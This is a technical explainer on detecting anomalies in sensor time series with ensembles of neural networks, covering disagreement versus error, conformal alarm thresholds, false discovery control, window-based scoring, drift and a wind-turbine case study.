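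Jiang and colleagues proved that if the votes of networks from every possible seed are calibrated, two random networks disagree as often, on average, as one random network is wrong. If a share q of the networks votes for class A on an input and the rest vote for class B, two random networks disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of all such inputs belongs to A. A random network is wrong with probability 1 − q on those inputs and q on the others, so its total error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.9, the disagreement and the error are both 18%.

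With more classes, the condition is that votes match frequencies when pooled over all the classes. For each q, among all pairings of an input with a class that gets a share q of the votes, a share q should be correct. The average departure from this, summed over q, is an upper limit on the gap between disagreement and error. The limit is loose. For networks that differed in their starting weights, it was about 10 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3.

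The networks' disagreement rate matches their error rate only on average over the dataset. On many individual inputs, they disagree more often than they are wrong, and on many others less often. A team could therefore use the disagreement rate to check each week whether a classifier is getting worse, but not to decide which input should raise an alarm.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. The condition must hold on the new data, but checking it requires labels that could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal add that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. Over many networks, the rate is the average of 1 − Σ_c p̄(c)², where p̄(c) is the share of votes for class c, so inherently ambiguous photographs also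 raise it.

In one experiment, 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified new images from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10, which has the same classes. Including images on which the networks disagreed more increased the calibration error, which was worse on CINIC-10. The test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relation seems to hold more broadly than the theory that explains it.

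*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, supports this. It tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including one based on agreement between models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy, where a rank correlation of 1 is perfect. The agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, including 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

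Yu and colleagues also checked the calibration condition, and it failed on both shifted datasets they examined. The calibration error was much larger on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches than on art and cartoon versions of ImageNet classes. Agreement still ranked the models better on the cells, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.93. This result supports using agreement to rank models, which requires only that less accurate models disagree more, but not to estimate their error rates, which requires the right level of disagreement.

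On some datasets, even the ranking was wrong, and models that agreed more tended to be less accurate. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was −0.64 on tissue slides from a new hospital and −0.53 on a group of chest X-rays, all from women who were ill. Models that wrongly call nearly all of these women healthy would agree almost perfectly, which may explain the X-ray result. A team without labels wouldn't know whether its dataset had this problem.

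### Setting the threshold

A known false-alarm rate doesn't require the score to match anything. The operators need only a sample of normal data:

1. Keep some normal data out of the training of every member.
2. Compute the anomaly score of each held-out input with the finished ensemble.
3. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these scores. For a false-alarm rate of about 1%, this is the value that 1% of them exceed.

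The conformal p-value makes the last step exact for small samples. With n held-out scores, a new input gets

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The alarm goes off when p is at most 0.01, or whatever false-alarm rate the operators accept. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. Ties only make p larger, so they don't raise that chance. A threshold of 0.01 requires at least 99 held-out scores, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With exactly 99, an input raises the alarm only if it scores higher than all of them.

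This reasoning requires the held-out and new normal inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Gillis and Trappenberg note that exchangeability fails when new inputs come from a different distribution. It also fails if the members trained on the "held-out" data, because they agree more on inputs they have learned, which makes the threshold too low. Dependence between neighbouring readings from one sensor is a further complication. If the held-out log contains an unnoticed leak, its high scores will raise the threshold and hide later leaks.

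A low p-value is also not, by itself, evidence of a fault. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), the hypothesis under test is that the new input follows the same distribution as the held-out data. That hypothesis can be false even when the pump is healthy.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out samples the operators might have drawn, but they have only one. With 99 held-out scores, the true rate exceeds 2% whenever none of them falls in the top 2% of normal scores, which happens about 14% of the time (0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 0.135). With 999 held-out scores, the chance is under 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proposes more cautious p-values for this reason. In its simulations, these p-values kept the expected share of false alarms within the chosen limit for at least 90% of users, each with one held-out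 set. Ordinary p-values did so only when the held-out sets were very large.

### Which data to hold out

Holding out data leaves less for training, but if each member holds out a different part, every example still helps to train most of the members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this with a single held-out set shared by all members, and with a compromise in which each member shares half of its held-out data with one neighbour and half with another. The compromise allows fair tests of pairs of members, but not of the whole ensemble.

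The comparison involved early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Stopping all the members together when the ensemble stopped improving gave consistently lower errors than stopping each at its own best point. The members trained for longer this way, and their disagreement fell on the tables, rose on the news articles and barely changed on the other two tasks. Separate held-out sets, which rule out joint stopping, did worst. Overlapping sets did better than a shared one on the graphs and tables when a large fraction of the data was held out.

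The case for a shared held-out set is even stronger when setting an alarm threshold. If five members each have a separate held-out set, four of them have trained on each held-out example. The members' spread on these examples is probably smaller than on new data, so a threshold based on it would cause extra false alarms.

Ensembles that share weights can hide this problem. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained BatchEnsembles in which each member had its own held-out images. When the members started out nearly alike, they performed about as well on their held-out images as on training images, and much better than on test images. The shared weights had evidently passed on what the other members learned from those images. Starting the members with random signs, which makes them differ more, largely prevented the leak.

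A shared held-out set of 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best for fitting a temperature. The threshold for a rare alarm may require far more data, and operators should set it on data they haven't used for early stopping or temperature scaling. Those steps adapt the ensemble to the held-out inputs, so new inputs are no longer quite exchangeable with them.

### How many alarms are real

If the pump's detector produces one score a minute, or 1,440 a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means an average of 14.4 false alarms per day of normal running. To get only one a week, the operators need a rate of 1 in 10,080. The smallest possible p-value must be no higher than that, which requires at least 10,079 held-out scores, or about a week of normal running that no ensemble member has trained on.

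As with the hydraulic pump's detectors, the share of alarms that are real also depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose one in 1,000 windows of readings is anomalous, and the detector catches 80% of the anomalous windows and raises false alarms on 1% of the normal ones. Of 100,000 windows, 100 are anomalous and cause 80 alarms. The other 99,900 are normal and cause 999 alarms. Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, or about 7%, are real.

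For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% while the detector still caught 80% of the anomalies. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually makes the detector miss more anomalies. Calibrating the alarm can't avoid this trade-off, and only a score that better separates anomalies from normal data can improve it.

When the operators review windows in batches, they can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, and flags the windows with the k smallest. The p-values depend on one another because they all use the same held-out scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. *Theoretical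 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that existing procedures for controlling the false discovery rate can still be used under this form of dependence.

The limit requires a lot of held-out data when anomalies are rare. With a batch of 1,000 windows, a limit of 10% and 99 held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is low enough only if the procedure flags at least 100 windows. Otherwise it flags none. Flagging a single anomalous window on its own requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, and therefore at least 9,999 held-out scores.

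## Scoring a time series: what the members disagree about, and when

The pump's sensors produce an unbroken series of readings, but a neural network usually needs an input of fixed size. The standard solution is to cut the series into windows. A window of length 20 holds 20 consecutive readings from each sensor, and moving it forward one step gives the next input.

An ensemble member doesn't have to receive every reading in a window. *DEAN-TS* (Katzke, 2023), a thesis on ensembles for time series, gives each member the current reading and a random selection of earlier ones. For example, a member that uses the readings one and three steps back takes readings 2, 4 and 5 as input at step 5. The members therefore differ in their inputs as well as their seeds.

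Neighbouring windows of length 20 share 19 readings, so it is easy to test a detector on data almost identical to its training data. For this reason, *MSAD* (Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose among anomaly detectors, keeps all the windows from one series on the same side of the split between training and test data. The pump's operators have only one long series, so they should hold out whole weeks and drop the windows that cross a boundary, so that no held-out window contains readings the members trained on.

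### What the members can disagree about

The members can produce several kinds of output from a window:

| Output | Disagreement | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the next readings | Variance of the forecasts | Actual reading minus mean forecast |
| Reconstruction of the window | Variance of the reconstructions | Actual reading minus mean reconstruction |
| Class, such as "normal running" or "cold start" | Mutual information or variance of the class probabilities | None, unless the true class becomes known |
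| Next state of a controlled system | Variance of the predicted states | Actual state minus mean prediction |

When the members predict classes, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasts, measures disagreement by taking the variance of each class's probability across members and summing over the classes. With K classes, the maximum is (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.67 for three, so a threshold chosen for one number of classes won't suit another.

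In a controlled system, the members need the control command as an input along with the current state. Without it, an ordinary command to speed up a pump would look like an unexplained change. The members can also output a correction to a measurement. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) uses the variance of the corrections that independently trained networks make to a gyro's readings.

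### Combining channels and forecast steps

A forecast for several sensors and several steps gives a whole grid of variances. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLVE*, a system that tries to predict anomalies before they happen, average over the C channels but keep a separate score for each future step t:

s(t) = (1/C) Σ_c variance of the predictions for channel c at step t

The average variance across channels depends heavily on their units. Suppose the standard deviation of the members' predictions is normally 0.1 bar for pressure and 2 litres per second for flow. The average variance is then (0.01 + 4)/2 = 2.005. If the standard deviation for pressure triples, the average rises only to 2.045, an increase of about 2% that would be easy to miss.

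A common remedy is to rescale each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. In *Unsupervised Time Series Outlier Detection with Diversity-Driven Convolutional Ensembles*, Campos, Kieu and colleagues (2021) do this before training. This puts the readings on one scale, but the members may still normally disagree more on a channel that is hard to predict. Dividing each channel's spread by its usual value corrects for this more directly. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), a study of fusion plasmas, does this for its single output, using the mean spread on validation data. In the pump example, the rescaled spreads would be 3 for pressure and 1 for flow, so their average would double from 1 to 2.

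Averaging also dilutes a fault in one of many channels. Taking the highest rescaled spread avoids this, but the threshold then has to come from the distribution of the maximum. With 52 independent channels and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, at least one channel would exceed its threshold on 41% of normal readings.

Forecast steps need similar treatment, because distant steps are harder to predict. *Revealing the temporal dynamics of antibiotic anomalies in the infant gut microbiome* (2025) gives three reasons why epistemic uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon: the outcomes are noisier, there are usually fewer training examples, and training puts less weight on long horizons. The predicted standard deviation omits this growth and is too small, so the study multiplies it by a factor that depends on the horizon. For a disagreement score, the simplest equivalent is to divide the spread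 at each horizon by its usual value there. Otherwise, with a single threshold for all horizons, most alarms would come from the most distant forecasts.

### A spike at step 100

Suppose the members forecast each pressure reading from the previous 20. The pressure is steady at 15 bar, jumps to 19 bar at step 100 and returns to 15 bar at step 101.

The forecast for step 100 uses steps 80 to 99, so the spike at step 100 does not affect how much the members disagree. If they forecast 15.0, 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 and 15.0 bar, their spread is 0.07 bar, which is normal for this ensemble. Only the residual, which is 4 bar, can flag this reading.

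The spike is in the window when the members forecast steps 101 to 120. If the training log contains no such spikes, each member may respond to it differently. For step 101 they might forecast 15.2, 16.1, 14.7, 17.0 and 15.5 bar, a spread of 0.89 bar, even though the pressure is already back to normal. At step 121 the spike has left the window, so the disagreement it caused ends.

Disagreement therefore flags unusual histories, while the residual flags unusual outcomes. The delay can be short, since the members can forecast step 101 as soon as the reading for step 100 arrives. But the members may not disagree at all. If every member has learned to ignore a single odd reading, the spread stays at 0.07 bar throughout.

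This timing assumes that the members take only past readings as input. If they also use the pump's current speed to predict its current pressure, an odd speed at step 100 can raise their disagreement at that step, but an odd pressure still can't.

Disagreement can also rise before the residual does, if the history becomes unusual before anything goes wrong. Jin and colleagues rely on this with a model that generates several possible futures from the latest window. The variance among them is the score for each future step, available before that step is observed. Training adds artificial anomalies to the model's internal representation of normal histories, then encourages varied futures for the altered histories and consistent ones for the rest. An ordinary deep ensemble gets no such training, so its members are less likely to diverge before a fault. Neither method can predict a sudden failure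 that leaves no trace in the earlier readings.

The futures in *EVOLVE* are also samples from one model, and their variance can mean something different from disagreement between separately trained networks. Suppose that in a familiar situation, an operator opens a valve about half the time, which lowers the pressure from 15 to 12 bar. Good samples would be split between 15 and 12, with a variance of 2.25. Five networks that each predict the average would all output 13.5, with a variance of zero. The samples vary because the outcome is random, even though the history is familiar.

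### Networks that reconstruct the window

An autoencoder reconstructs its whole input window, including the reading being scored, so both scores can respond at step 100. *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments* (2021) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of an ensemble's reconstructions. Each network also predicts the noise in each reading.

The scores depend on how much of the spike the members reproduce. If they all reconstruct 15 bar, the residual is 4 bar and they don't disagree. If they all copy the spike and output 19 bar, both scores are near zero and the detector misses it. The members disagree only if some of them copy more of the spike than others. A forecaster can't copy the reading at step 100 because that reading isn't part of its input, which is an advantage when faults are sudden.

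Overlapping windows also give several reconstructions of the same reading. Step 100 is in every window that ends between steps 100 and 119. Campos and colleagues use only the last reading in each window (except in the first window), so the score for step 100 is ready at step 100. Katzke averages the outputs of all the windows that contain a reading, which should make the score steadier but means that it isn't final until step 119. Sylligardos and colleagues describe methods that give one score to a whole window. They line these scores up with the series by repeating the first and last scores for half a window's length. This puts each score near the middle of its window, so it depends on about ten later readings. The delay doesn't matter in a benchmark on recorded data, but it would make a live alarm about ten minutes late if readings arrive once a minute.

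### Dividing the residual by the predicted spread

The residual and the disagreement can be combined into one score by dividing the size of the residual by the total predicted standard deviation:

score = |reading − mean prediction| / √(average predicted variance + variance of the members' means)

*Merlion* (Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues, 2021), a software library for time series, offers a similar score, which divides the residual by the forecaster's own standard error if it has one. In the spike example, suppose the members predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. At step 100 the total standard deviation is 0.21 bar and the score is about 19. At step 101 the mean forecast is 15.7 bar, so the residual is 0.7 bar, but the total standard deviation has risen to 0.91 bar and the score is only 0.8. This low score is correct because the error at step 101 is a consequence of the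 odd window.

Including disagreement in the denominator also makes the detector less sensitive just after something strange has happened. If a real fault had kept the pressure at 17 bar at step 101, the residual would have been 1.3 bar and the score 1.4, well below a typical threshold of 3. Dividing by the predicted noise alone would have given 6.5. Because disagreement can only lower the score, this formula flags unusual outcomes but not unusual histories.

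Some detectors rely on ensemble members agreeing on anomalies. *VariaFlow* (2026) looks for disease in medical images by generating several healthy-looking reconstructions of each image. Its score is the difference between the image and the median reconstruction, divided by the standard deviation of the reconstructions. Healthy tissue that naturally varies gets varied reconstructions and a low score, while diseased tissue gets consistent reconstructions that differ from the image, and a high score. The method fails if the reconstructions of diseased tissue also vary.

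The antibiotics study suggests flagging points with high epistemic uncertainty, because a detector can't reliably classify them as normal. For the pump, this would mean two alarms with different messages, one for the divided residual and one for the disagreement. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is at most 1%. *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification* (2022) tested a related method, which can leave inputs unclassified when the detector's total uncertainty is high, and found that this improved results on several public datasets.

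The mean prediction is a poor reference when several distinct futures are possible. In the valve example, readings of 12 and 15 bar are both normal, but each is 1.5 bar from the mean of 13.5. Li, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space*, compare each new satellite observation with both the mean forecast and the closest of several sampled forecasts, in units of the predicted standard deviation. If a farmer may either replant a field or leave it fallow, either outcome can then match one of the samples. On a global test of unusual changes to the land, their method raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 41.6% to 48.7%. That gain is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the closest forecast contributed. Drawing more samples also brings the closest one nearer to any observation, including an anomalous one, so the number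 of samples has to stay the same once the threshold is set.

A trained detector can also learn how to combine the residuals with a measure of uncertainty. *KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry* (2026) takes forecasts from Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, and gives the detector the residuals and the widths of the prediction intervals as separate features. The widths come from a single model, so they measure that model's uncertainty, not disagreement among ensemble members.

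### Adding the spread to the residual

Klevak, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Bag Anomaly Detection*, add the two quantities instead. Their data are tables, such as records of house sales. For each column, they train a random forest, an ensemble of 500 decision trees, to predict that column from all the others. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, and only the trees that did not train on a given row help to score it. For a numerical column, the score is the average squared error of those trees' predictions x̂ₜ, which splits exactly:

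(1/T) Σ (x̂ₜ − x)² = (1/T) Σ (x̂ₜ − x̄)² + (x̄ − x)²

Here x is the recorded value and x̄ is the mean of the T predictions. The cross term vanishes because the predictions' distances from their own mean add up to zero. The first term on the right is the trees' disagreement and the second is the squared residual. (Klevak and colleagues call the first "uncertainty" and the second "disagreement", meaning disagreement with the recorded value.)

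They want both terms because each detects a different kind of anomaly. The trees make contradictory predictions for a very unusual house, so the first term is large. If somebody types an extra zero in the price of an ordinary house, the trees agree on a price and the second term is large.

In the spike example, the sum is 16.0 at step 100, nearly all of it from the squared residual. At step 101 it is 1.12, with 0.63 from the disagreement and 0.49 from the squared residual. A normal step gives about 0.04, so the sum would flag both steps, whereas the divided residual flagged only the first. However, if the pressure normally fluctuated by 1 bar, the squared residual would often be around 1 and would hide a rise of 0.63 in the disagreement.

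To combine columns, Klevak and colleagues rescale each column's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This is risky when a column has extreme values, because one price with three extra zeros would push all the other price scores close to 0.

The bootstrap needs some care on a time series because neighbouring windows overlap. If a tree did not train on the window ending at step 100, there is an 86% chance that it trained on at least one of the two neighbouring windows, each of which shares 19 of its 20 readings with the omitted window. Leaving out whole blocks of time would avoid this.

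### Averaging the scores of several detectors

In many papers on time series, "ensemble" means several detectors, each with its own anomaly score, combined by taking the average or median of the scores. A large difference between the detectors' scores doesn't count as a sign of an anomaly, as with Xia and Bouganis's averaged scores.

Kieu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection for Time Series with Recurrent Autoencoder Ensembles*, train up to 40 recurrent autoencoders, which process a window one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Each network also has connections that skip between 1 and 10 steps, and each is missing a random set of connections. The anomaly score is the median of the networks' squared reconstruction errors. They chose the median because some networks may learn to reproduce the outliers in the training data, and these networks affect a median less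 than a mean. They tested one ensemble whose networks were trained separately and another whose networks were trained jointly. One or the other had the best result in 10 of 13 cases, and adding networks improved the results.

They left out connections because they thought autoencoders with the same structure would be too similar to help. Fort and colleagues' results on image classifiers suggest that different random seeds might have been enough.

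The mean of the members' squared errors includes their disagreement, by the identity from the out-of-bag method, but the median can miss it. Suppose the actual reading is 15 bar, four members reconstruct 15 and the fifth reconstructs 19. The mean squared error is 3.2, of which 2.56 is disagreement, while the median squared error is zero. The median protects against one bad network, but it also removes any warning that comes from a minority of the members.

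Campos and colleagues go further in creating differences and then discard them in the same way. They train convolutional autoencoders one after another. Each starts with a random share of the previous network's weights, and its loss is

squared reconstruction error − λ × squared distance from the ensemble's average output

where λ sets the reward for being different. The final score is again the median reconstruction error. They also avoid choosing the settings with the lowest reconstruction error, because a network that reconstructs everything well may have learned the outliers too. They pick the settings with the median error instead.

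Merlion combines detectors of different kinds, whose scores have different units. It converts each score into a z-score according to its rank, so a score higher than 95% of earlier ones becomes 1.96, and then averages the z-scores. An ensemble of three detectors had the best F1 on two of four collections of series and the second best on the other two, making it more consistent than any single detector.

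Sylligardos and colleagues use the plain average of 12 detectors as a baseline on a benchmark of more than 1,900 series. The average was more accurate than any single detector, but it requires running all 12. Detection was up to 1.9 times as accurate as with the average when a trained classifier picked suitable detectors for each series. When the test series came from a new domain, picking one detector was no better than averaging them all, and picking several did about as well as the average in much less time. These results support combining detectors, but they aren't evidence about disagreement, because an average doesn't measure it. For example, two detectors with z-scores of 2 and 2 have the same average as two with 0 and 4.

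Katzke's method adds up only the positive z-scores, so a reading with strongly positive z-scores from half the members and strongly negative ones from the other half scores higher than a reading with z-scores near zero from all of them. In one example, this made anomalies look more clearly separated from normal readings, but the AUROC hardly changed.

Jung, Ramanan and colleagues (2021), in *Time Series Anomaly Detection with label-free Model Selection*, use disagreement to decide how much to trust each detector, rather than to score readings. They retrain each detector on random parts of the data and estimate how much the results vary. If a share v of the retrained copies flag a reading as an anomaly, the variance is v(1 − v), which is at most 0.25. The detector's weight is proportional to 1 minus four times its average variance, so a detector whose copies always split evenly gets no weight.

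### Neighbouring scores are not independent

The false-alarm guarantee of conformal p-values requires exchangeable scores. Scores from overlapping windows are not exchangeable, because one odd reading can raise 20 scores in a row.

As an extreme example, suppose the operators hold out 1,000 normal scores that come in 50 runs of 20 equal scores. A new score gets a p-value of at most 0.01 only if no more than nine held-out scores equal or exceed it, so here it must exceed all 50 runs. A new normal score from a later, unrelated time does so with probability 1/51. The average false-alarm rate is therefore about 2%, twice the intended 1%. Any one held-out set of this kind has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of giving a rate above 2%, compared with under 1% for 1,000 independent scores.

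Practical systems usually handle the resulting bursts of alarms with extra rules. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe one rule that alerts a person only if two high scores occur within, say, an hour, and another that blocks further alerts for about as long as an anomaly usually lasts. They report that such rules often make a larger share of alarms real without missing many more anomalies, but the rules come with no guarantee.

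Requiring two high scores is also a weaker check when the windows overlap, because a single bad reading stays in the window for 20 steps and can produce both. For a disagreement score, it would be better to require two high scores at least 20 steps apart, although this delays the alarm. Suppressing further alerts after the first does help, since it turns a run of 20 high scores into one alarm. Operators care about the number of alerts, and they can count these for any set of rules by running the complete system on several held-out weeks.

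Smoothing the scores is another way to remove isolated peaks. *COGNOS* (2025) argues that ordinary training gives noisy anomaly scores with poor statistical properties. It adds a constraint on the residuals during training and then smooths the scores. Strong smoothing let less noise through than weak smoothing, and a larger share of the alarms were real. Smoothing also makes neighbouring scores more dependent on each other, so the threshold has to come from smoothed held-out scores.

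Another mistake is to set the threshold using the training data. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) fits several thresholds to the forecaster's residuals on its training data, including one meant to flag about 1% of normal readings. On new data, it is likely to flag a larger share of normal readings, as a threshold on disagreement would if set the same way.

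### Trend and season

If a reading rises steadily over the years, it eventually leaves the range of the training data, and the members may then disagree about normal windows. A detector trained only on summer data has the same problem in winter.

One remedy is to split the series into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder, which add up to the original. Katzke does this with STL, a standard method that fits smooth curves to nearby readings, and gives different members different combinations of the three parts. The method requires a fairly smooth trend and a regular period. Merlion includes a test for the period, based on how strongly readings correlate with those one cycle earlier. It also has a simple detector that compares each reading with the historical mean and standard deviation for the same part of the week. The operators could treat disagreement the same way, with a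 separate threshold for the hours when the pump usually starts up.

Smoothing methods such as STL normally use readings from before and after each point. In a live system the later readings don't exist yet, so the trend at the newest point is less certain than it was in the recorded data.

Many networks instead subtract each window's own mean and divide by its standard deviation. Jin and colleagues' model also normalises its windows. This handles slow trends but can hide real faults. If a leak lowers the pressure from 15 to 12 bar and it stays there, later windows look the same as those before the leak once their means are subtracted, so the lower pressure doesn't make the members disagree. Giving the members the mean as an extra input would keep that information. *DeepBooTS* (2025) adds that the variance of such series can remain very unstable even after this kind of normalisation.

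### Drift and retraining

The relation between the sensors can also change slowly, for example as the pump wears. The pump's scores then rise week by week even though it has no fault. Averaging the members' forecasts doesn't solve this because, as *DeepBooTS* notes, it leaves their bias, or shared error, unchanged.

The usual response is to retrain on recent data. In Merlion's tests, the researchers retrained each detector daily or hourly but left the calibration and threshold unchanged. This seems risky for a disagreement score, because retraining changes the members' spread and the old threshold may no longer fit. Operators should set a new threshold after each retraining, using recent data that no member has trained on. They also need to check the recent data for faults, because members trained on a month of readings from a slowly leaking pump will learn to agree on readings that show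 the leak.

Adding members can be safer than replacing them. Hu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection via Dynamic Model Pool & Ensembling*, keep a pool of autoencoders trained on different data. When a new series arrives, a small network predicts how well each autoencoder will reconstruct it. If too few are suitable, the system trains a new one without changing the others. When the pool gets too large, the system merges similar pairs by averaging their weights. The anomaly score is again an average, taken over the highest-ranked autoencoders.

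The system had the best or joint best result in 8 of 21 comparisons, across seven datasets and three measures. On SWaT, one of the industrial datasets, it did much worse than Campos and colleagues' ensemble, scoring 0.10 against 0.38 on one measure of precision and recall. One of its threshold options flags a fixed percentage of the scores, which adapts to any drift but also raises alarms when nothing is wrong.

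### Forecasts fed back as inputs

To forecast 20 steps ahead, many models forecast one step, treat the result as a real reading, and repeat. Merlion's tree-based forecasters work this way. Small differences between members' forecasts can then grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar data.

How much the members' forecasts differ at long range depends on whether the system amplifies or dampens small changes. Suppose one member multiplies the latest reading by 1.01 at each step and another by 0.99. Starting from 1, their forecasts differ by 0.02 after one step and by 0.40 after 20. If they multiply by 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the forecasts also differ by 0.02 after one step, but after 20 steps both forecasts, and the difference between them, are practically zero.

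The disagreement also depends on what each member receives as input. If every member continues from its own forecasts, their differences accumulate from step to step. If they all continue from the ensemble's mean forecast, the disagreement at each step is only about that step. Using each member's own forecasts is better for estimating how far the future could diverge, and using the mean makes it easier to see where in the forecast the members start to disagree.

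Autoencoders that rebuild a window one step at a time have a similar problem. *Time Series Anomaly Detection with Multiresolution Ensemble Decoding* uses several decoders with outputs of different lengths, so that a coarse reconstruction with few steps can guide the more detailed ones. Another solution is to forecast a distant time directly, without first predicting the dates in between. Li, Jaffer and colleagues do this by giving their model the target date as an input.

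For the pump, the safest choice is to forecast one step ahead from real readings. An early warning needs longer forecasts, and the operators can then compare the spread at each horizon with its usual value there. This corrects for the spread's average growth with horizon, but the score will still be high in a familiar operating condition where the pump is unusually sensitive to small changes.

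## New conditions or a fault: what disagreement tells an operator

Suppose the pump's operators start running it faster than at any time in the training log. The new readings are out-of-distribution and the ensemble members may disagree about them, but nothing is wrong with the pump. The members may also disagree when a blockage breaks the usual relation between speed and flow. The operators want an alarm only for the blockage, but they can't distinguish it from the new speed by the size of the disagreement.

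Some designers make their detectors raise an alarm when the ensemble members disagree, because they take disagreement to mean that something unfamiliar is happening. Others take it to mean that the prediction is unreliable, so their detectors discount the residual and raise fewer alarms.

Jin and colleagues raise an alarm when several forecasts disagree, using the variance among them as the anomaly score. Their system samples several versions of the recent history and passes each through two decoders, one for disturbances that die out and one for disturbances that grow, then blends the two forecasts. It did better than earlier methods on six real-world datasets, but the forecasts all come from one specially trained network, so this is weak evidence about ensembles of independently trained members.

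### Discounting the residual

Zgraggen, Pizza and Goren Huber (2022), in *Uncertainty Informed Anomaly Scores with Deep Learning*, use disagreement to prevent false alarms. They had four years of ten-minute average readings from one wind turbine. Their networks predict the temperature of a gearbox bearing from wind speed, outside temperature, output power and rotational speed. The networks train only on healthy data, so a bearing much hotter than predicted suggests a fault.

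The conventional score compares each residual with the residuals on the training data:

conventional score = F(residual; mean and standard deviation of the training residuals)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of a bell curve, which gives the probability that a random draw is lower than a given value. The scale is the same for every reading. If the training data cover only the summer, healthy winter readings can have large residuals and raise false alarms.

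The new score uses a separate bell curve for each reading:

uncertainty-informed score = F(y; μ̃, σ̃)

where y is the measured temperature, μ̃ the ensemble's prediction and σ̃ its total uncertainty. To get them, Zgraggen and colleagues train 30 convolutional networks that each output a mean and a variance, with dropout left on at prediction time. They draw one random value from each network's bell curve, then take the mean and standard deviation of the 30 values. On average, the variance of these values is the ensemble's total variance, so disagreement widens the curve. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds 0.9999, which requires a temperature at least 3.72σ̃ above the prediction.

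The networks also have to predict the noise. The researchers trained 30 networks to output plain temperatures and used only their spread as σ̃. To measure calibration error, they compared the share of readings that should fall below each of several levels with the share that did, then added up the squared differences. With a full year of training data, the error was 0.31 for the plain networks and 0.01 for those that also predicted a variance. When both kinds trained on three summer months and predicted winter temperatures, the error was 0.33 for the plain networks and 0.06 for the others.

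Drawing a single value from each network makes σ̃ noisier than it needs to be. If a healthy reading and the 30 draws all come from the same normal distribution, the reading divided by this noisy scale follows a t-distribution and exceeds the threshold about 0.05% of the time instead of 0.01%. With a reading every ten minutes, that means about 26 false alarms a year instead of five. Calculating the total variance directly from the networks' means and variances would remove most of this noise.

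The table gives each score's average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are real across alarm thresholds. Both columns use test data covering the whole year.

| Score | Trained on a full year | Trained on three summer months |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Predicted noise only | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Predicted noise and disagreement | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The new score helps mainly when the training data leave out some healthy conditions, as intended, but the gain is small. Some of it may come from averaging the networks' predictions. The score based on predicted noise alone used the residuals of a single network, while the full score used the residuals of the ensemble's mean, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.71 doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

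The labels are a bigger problem, because the researchers had no record of which readings were faulty. They labelled a reading "faulty" if its residual from the plain ensemble, trained on the full year, was above the 95% level. The test therefore measures how well each score reproduces another model's large residuals, some of which may come from healthy readings. The paper doesn't explain why the conventional score reached only 0.74 with a full year of training, even though it should rank readings by nearly the same residual that defined the labels.

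Zgraggen and colleagues report that the new score avoids most of the false alarms in winter, but they base this on plots of the residuals over four years and don't count the alarms. They also found that training on winter data and testing in summer caused a milder shift, so the method has more to correct when it is trained on summer data.

### The same residual, with and without disagreement

Suppose a bearing is 6 °C hotter than predicted, and the members predict noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. On a familiar summer day their means differ by only 0.2 °C, so the total uncertainty is √(1.5² + 0.2²) = 1.51 °C. The residual is 3.97 times that, the score is 0.99996, and the alarm goes off.

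On an unfamiliar winter day the means differ by 3.7 °C. This raises the total uncertainty to 3.99 °C, so the same residual is only 1.5 times the uncertainty, and the score is 0.93. It would take a residual of almost 15 °C to trigger the alarm.

If the bearing is healthy and the networks can't predict how it behaves in the cold, the lower score is right. If the bearing is failing, the detector misses the fault until the bearing gets much hotter. The score can't distinguish the two cases, because the residual and the uncertainty are the same in both.

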